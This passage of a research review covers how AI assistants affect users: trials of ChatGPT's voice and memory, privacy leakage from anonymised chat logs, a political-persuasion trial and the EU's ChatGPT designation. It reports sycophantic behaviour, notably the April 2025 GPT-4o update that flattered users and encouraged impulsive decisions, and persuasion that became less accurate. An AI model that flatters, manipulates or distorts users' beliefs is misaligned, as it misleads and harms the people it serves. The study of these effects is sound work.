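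After messages about inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice or practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked follow-up questions. The users and study designs also differed, and the Character.AI chats involved 112 different characters, so these differences can't be attributed to the software alone.

The change over the four weeks is more informative, because the same people were talking to the same chatbot. The probability that it asked a follow-up question after a message about inner distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the last. It became more likely to set limits or refer people elsewhere. The decline remained when the researchers held the mix of message types at its first-week level, so a change in the kinds of problem people brought doesn't fully explain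 it. But the chatbot had a memory, and it may have asked less because it already had more information. The study didn't test whether people felt worse as a result.

One reply type, agreement with a belief the user has just expressed, comes close to measuring sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4.1 agreed several times as often after a statement of belief as after any other type of message, although it was still more likely to ask a question. The three chatbots did not differ clearly on this measure.

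Agreement isn't always sycophantic, because the user may be right. To tell the difference, an auditor can script two users who differ only in their opinion. For example, both might describe the same week at work, but one thinks the boss is plotting against them and the other thinks the boss is just busy. If an assistant supports the plot theory in 60% of its replies to the first user and 20% of its replies to the second, the user's opinion accounts for a difference of 40 percentage points. Some of that difference might be reasonable, because a person who suspects a plot may have seen more than they describe. On a factual question, such as whether a vaccine causes autism, the difference should be zero.

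### What anonymised conversations reveal

Unlike a TikTok history, which lists videos, a ChatGPT history contains the user's own words about their work, health and family. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million donated messages, 34.5% contained personal information.

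They then removed every message that a filter flagged as stating the user's age, gender, religion or similar traits, and asked Llama 3.3, a freely available language model, to guess the users' traits from the rest. The table compares its accuracy, calculated from the results for each group, with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Always naming the largest group |
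|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age, in four brackets | 52% | 40% |

When the model guessed a person's country or gender correctly, it usually settled on the answer within the first 5% of their messages. But it was much better at guessing countries than the other two traits, and some countries were easy to guess. A history in Portuguese suggests Brazil, and because the filter targeted statements about the user, it may have left local place names in the text.

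The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men, and it correctly identified only half of the women. It often classified Nigerians and Pakistanis as American or British if they had good English or technical skills. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An advertiser that used such guesses would reveal personal details about some users and misjudge others.

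The result undermines the idea that researchers can safely publish conversations once they have deleted names and personal statements, although guessing someone's country reveals far less than finding out their name. It also casts doubt on a remedy that Dash and colleagues propose, in which software rewords questions before ChatGPT receives them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. The rewording removes the statement that the user smokes cannabis, but a history full of such questions would still suggest that they do.

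Donors can't consent on behalf of everyone they write about, and Karnam and colleagues found that friends and family were among the most common subjects of personal disclosures. Their team keeps the conversations on secure servers and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. Zhang and colleagues used a model on their own server to summarise the raw chats and paraphrased every example they published. These privacy precautions make it difficult for other researchers to check the labels or repeat the analysis.

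## AI assistants: experiments on users and legal access to company data

In 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, most of the emotional signs that OpenAI looked for appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison and a trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text. In the trial, people who spoke were not clearly more emotional than those who typed. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

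Chat logs alone could not have shown this. Several randomised trials now exist, though companies that make assistants ran or helped run some of the most informative ones.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI ran the voice trial with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. Each participant got a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned people to text, a businesslike "neutral" voice or a warmer "engaging" voice. It also assigned them a daily personal topic, a daily impersonal topic or a free choice of topic. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people at the end.

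Among people who used ChatGPT for equal amounts of time, those with a voice version finished slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a 1–4 scale, depending on the version. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 or 0.11 points on a 1–5 scale. People given personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

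The voices changed loneliness very little, by about 0.05 standard deviations (the standard deviation at the start was 0.77). With about 330 people per version, an effect that small is normally hard to tell from chance, even after adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start.

Comparing people with equal usage also creates a problem, because the voices changed usage. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. In an invented example, voice lowers dependence by 0.1 points at any given length of use but adds two minutes a day, and each extra minute raises dependence by 0.05 points. Giving everyone voice would then leave dependence unchanged, but comparing people with equal usage would show a 0.1-point reduction.

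Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT, and they spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and those with less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. Adjusting for starting scores, as Fang and colleagues did, can't account for changes during the month, such as a breakup in the second week that makes someone both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

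On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out the holidays or the season as the cause. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. The nine groups finished at similar sizes, which is mildly reassuring, but people who found the daily chats upsetting may have dropped out of all of them.

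The trial used the real ChatGPT app, so it came closer to a deployed product than most experiments. But the team had rewritten the voices' instructions, and participants couldn't pick the voice they heard. Phang and colleagues also report that a platform limitation let the voice groups type, which Fang and colleagues don't mention. Any typing would have made the groups more alike and the measured effects smaller.

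### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested the effects of giving an assistant information about its user. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited people through Prolific to have one 15-to-20-minute conversation a day for five days, on topics such as how to set boundaries in a relationship. The control version kept no information between sessions. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The results cover 992 people.

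Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't measurably make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups. Averaged over the five days, it was 0.025 points higher with memory than without, with a margin of error of about 0.25 points. The trial therefore rules out a large effect, but memory could still add as much closeness as nearly two extra days of use.

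The transcripts contain weak evidence that people disclosed more about themselves to the version with memory, a change that didn't appear in the surveys. People revealed personal information 3.34 times on average with the memory version and 3.04 times with the control, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The count also rose faster from day to day with memory. This exploratory result wasn't corrected for the number of outcomes tested, so it needs repeating. When participants rated how intimate their conversations had been, the groups didn't differ.

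After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the memory group's reaction, because on the first day the chatbot had nothing to remember. A better explanation, given in a footnote, is that both personalised versions had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies. So the trial tested the wording of those instructions as well as memory.

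After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The decline could matter a lot if it lasted, but here too everyone had used a chatbot, so something other than chatbot use might have caused it. The difference between the survey and control groups is better evidence. It was significant for asking experts (0.30 points) but not for asking friends.

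The experiment differed from ordinary use. The researchers chose the topics and told the chatbot to stay on them and not to guess at facts people hadn't mentioned. A real assistant can collect notes for months, on everything from tax returns to medical symptoms. A four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, likewise found that memory had no effect on emotional health, though people came to see the assistant more as a friend than as a tool.

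### Changing political opinions

Akbulut and colleagues also cite a far larger trial, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. It involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. In the average condition, they moved people's agreement with a political statement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

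Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

This is much stronger evidence of an effect on opinions than any audit of a feed has produced. But the researchers chose the topic and told the models to persuade. When someone asks ChatGPT to explain a party's tax policy, the user has chosen the topic and nobody has told the model to persuade them. Like Powermeter's swaps of search results, the trial measured how much people can be influenced, not how much any product influences them. Estimating a product's influence would also require knowing how often people discuss politics with an assistant and which way its ordinary answers lean.

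### What companies find in their own logs

In the other half of their study, Phang and colleagues used a language model to check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. This produced about 36 million classifications without anyone reading the conversations. The team focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, defined as people who had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

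Even among roughly 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never showed most of the signs. A small minority showed them regularly, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Outside researchers would struggle to study such people by recruiting a panel. If one user in 1,000 had this kind of relationship with ChatGPT (an invented figure), a panel of 1,000 users would include about one of them, while OpenAI could find them all.

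Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. Emotional signs in their conversations mostly stayed level or became less common, but they increased for a small group. Some decline was likely anyway, because people entered the sample on an unusually busy day and may have been going through an unusual time. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused the increases in the small group.

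Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applied a similar method to 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. It searched for cases in which the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality or push them towards judgements and actions that weren't really their own. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of disempowerment, which is a reason not to train assistants on approval alone. The study judged this potential from transcripts, so it couldn't determine whether users had actually lost any independence.

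Outsiders can't verify much of this because they can't draw their own sample of conversations, or read the ones a classifier labelled to see how often it was wrong. OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, and for the voice-user study it didn't store the text of the conversations. It published the classifiers' instructions, so researchers can apply them to donated ChatGPT histories and check the labels by hand. That would test the classifiers, but not the figures for ChatGPT's users as a whole.

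### A search engine that also chats

The DSA could give researchers access to these logs. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. This is the first such designation for an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

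OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. Search Engine Journal points out that this figure is for ChatGPT search. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Neither figure includes people who use ChatGPT without its online search features.

It's unclear whether the designation covers ordinary chat. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer questions, according to a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), written before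 the decision, argued that ChatGPT was partly a search engine and partly a platform.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the decision does not cover most conversations. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if they go on to discuss whom to vote for.

OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a related system. This seems the more workable reading, because an assistant may search the web for one reply and not for the next. If only replies that used search counted, OpenAI would have to assess just part of a conversation. But no regulator or court has settled the question, and much of the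 research on assistants, including every trial described above, concerns chat.

### Records to request and the privacy of conversations

Once the obligations apply, vetted researchers can ask for OpenAI's internal records under Article 40(4), through the same procedure as for a social network. The table lists some records that would help measure influence, if OpenAI has them.

| Record | What researchers could learn from it |
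|---|---|
| Results of tests that gave a new version to randomly chosen users | The version's effect on how much, and for what, people use ChatGPT |
| Weekly counts of emotional signs, by age group and model version | How common such conversations are, and among whom |
| Sources shown in search answers and the links people opened | Which publishers users see and visit |
| Dated list of changes to models and their instructions | When to look for sudden changes in behaviour |

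As with feeds, the test results would be the most valuable of these. If regulators interpret the designation narrowly, researchers would have the best chance of getting the search records.

Conversation text would be much harder to get, because even without names, a long history can reveal a lot about its author. A regulator might reasonably refuse to release the text if less revealing data would answer the question, or might allow access only inside a secure system.

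Researchers could instead write the instructions for a classifier and have OpenAI run it over the data on its own computers, so that they receive only labels and totals. OpenAI's own study worked in much the same way, so the technical obstacles can't be very large. To estimate the classifier's error rate, the researchers could run it on donated conversations, which they are allowed to read. The estimate would be too low if donors had held back the ambiguous or painful chats on which a classifier makes the most mistakes.

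The DSA's separate right to public data will probably help less. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but most conversations are private.

### An experiment with ChatGPT's memory

Outsiders could run a useful experiment without any of these records. ChatGPT's users can switch its memory on or off, much as users of X can switch feeds. A team could recruit regular users, ask a random half to keep memory on and the rest to keep it off for eight weeks, and survey everyone before and after. The second group would have to turn off every feature that carries information from one chat to another, or the two groups would differ less than planned.

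At the end, participants would download and donate their ChatGPT histories. Memories saved during the experiment would show many of the people who hadn't kept the memory setting off. The files would also contain conversations from before the experiment, providing a baseline for each person. The researchers could compare how much the two groups disclosed, how often they sought emotional support, and how they answered survey questions on loneliness and dependence. They should compare people by assigned setting, as in the feed-switching experiment on X.

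The experiment needs a lot of people. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number required in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations,

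n ≈ 16 / 0.1² = 1,600

The team would need 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 altogether. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect an effect of 0.3. They aimed for 380 people per group instead of 178 because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting that effect and had to correct for testing many outcomes. Their null results are therefore only weak evidence against effects of 0.1 or less.

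The team needs 3,200 people to finish. About 90% of those who started the five-day trial completed it, and at that rate the team would have to start with about 3,550 people. At the four-week trial's 39% completion rate, it would have to recruit about 8,300. The four-week trial paid $100 to each person who finished, and paying 3,200 people the same amount would cost $320,000.

If 10% of each group ignored their assigned setting, the measured effect would shrink from 0.1 to 0.08, and the required sample size would rise to 16 / 0.08² = 2,500 people per group.

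The baseline survey can more than make up for this. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.36, which reduces the 2,500 to 900. Such a correlation is plausible for loneliness, which changes slowly, but the reduction would be much smaller for a measure that fluctuates from week to week.

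An effect of 0.1 standard deviations may still be too much to expect. Quitting Facebook for six weeks improved people's mood by only 0.06 standard deviations, and switching off a chatbot's memory is a much smaller change than quitting Facebook. The experiment is more likely to detect a change in what people tell ChatGPT than in how lonely they feel.

Participants would also know which setting they had, so someone who finds memory creepy might report feeling better without it. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, add that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. Both groups would know this, which keeps the comparison fair, but if people took their most private problems to another chatbot, the experiment would miss the conversations where memory may matter most.

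Even a perfect version would measure only the effect of memory. To measure the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, researchers would need a group that stopped using it and a record of what those people used instead.

### Updates as natural experiments

Companies sometimes change an assistant for all users at once, which lets outsiders compare users' behaviour before and after the change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

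Researchers with donated histories could measure how often ChatGPT agreed with users' stated beliefs before, during and after those days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it agreed 30% of the time in the weeks before, 45% during the update and 32% afterwards. The average of the two ordinary periods is 31%, so the estimated effect is 14 percentage points. The reversal makes this estimate more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison, because any other cause would have to start and stop on the same dates.

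Researchers would still need to check other explanations for any rise in agreement. The update was live mainly over a weekend, when people may ask for more personal advice. The previous weekend was Easter, so several ordinary weekends would make a better comparison. Users had also begun to share absurd examples of flattery online, and some will have tried to provoke more. Researchers could exclude conversations that mention the controversy and check whether agreement rose just as much for people who kept asking the same kinds of question.

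The four days of the update don't provide much data. The 300 histories that Karnam and colleagues collected contain about 460 conversations per person. If those were spread evenly over two years, the whole group would have had only about 750 conversations during the update, and most wouldn't have included a belief for ChatGPT to agree with. That might be enough to detect a large change in the replies, but it's too little to show how the replies affected people, and the donors weren't answering regular surveys at the time.

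Akbulut and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest what to look for. In one, sycophantic advice made people less willing to behave considerately in a conflict, and in the other, three weeks of such advice made contact with other people less satisfying. A permanent update would give such effects more time to appear. Researchers could prepare for the next update by surveying a panel every month, collecting its members' histories and sending the same scripted questions to ChatGPT each week. This would give them baseline measurements, which can't be collected once the old version is gone.

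OpenAI had better evidence about the April update than any panel could supply, because it had tested the new version on a small share of users before the release. It later said that these users seemed to like it. If OpenAI kept the records and a regulator approved the request, vetted researchers could check whether they also came to rely on ChatGPT more than users who still had the old version.
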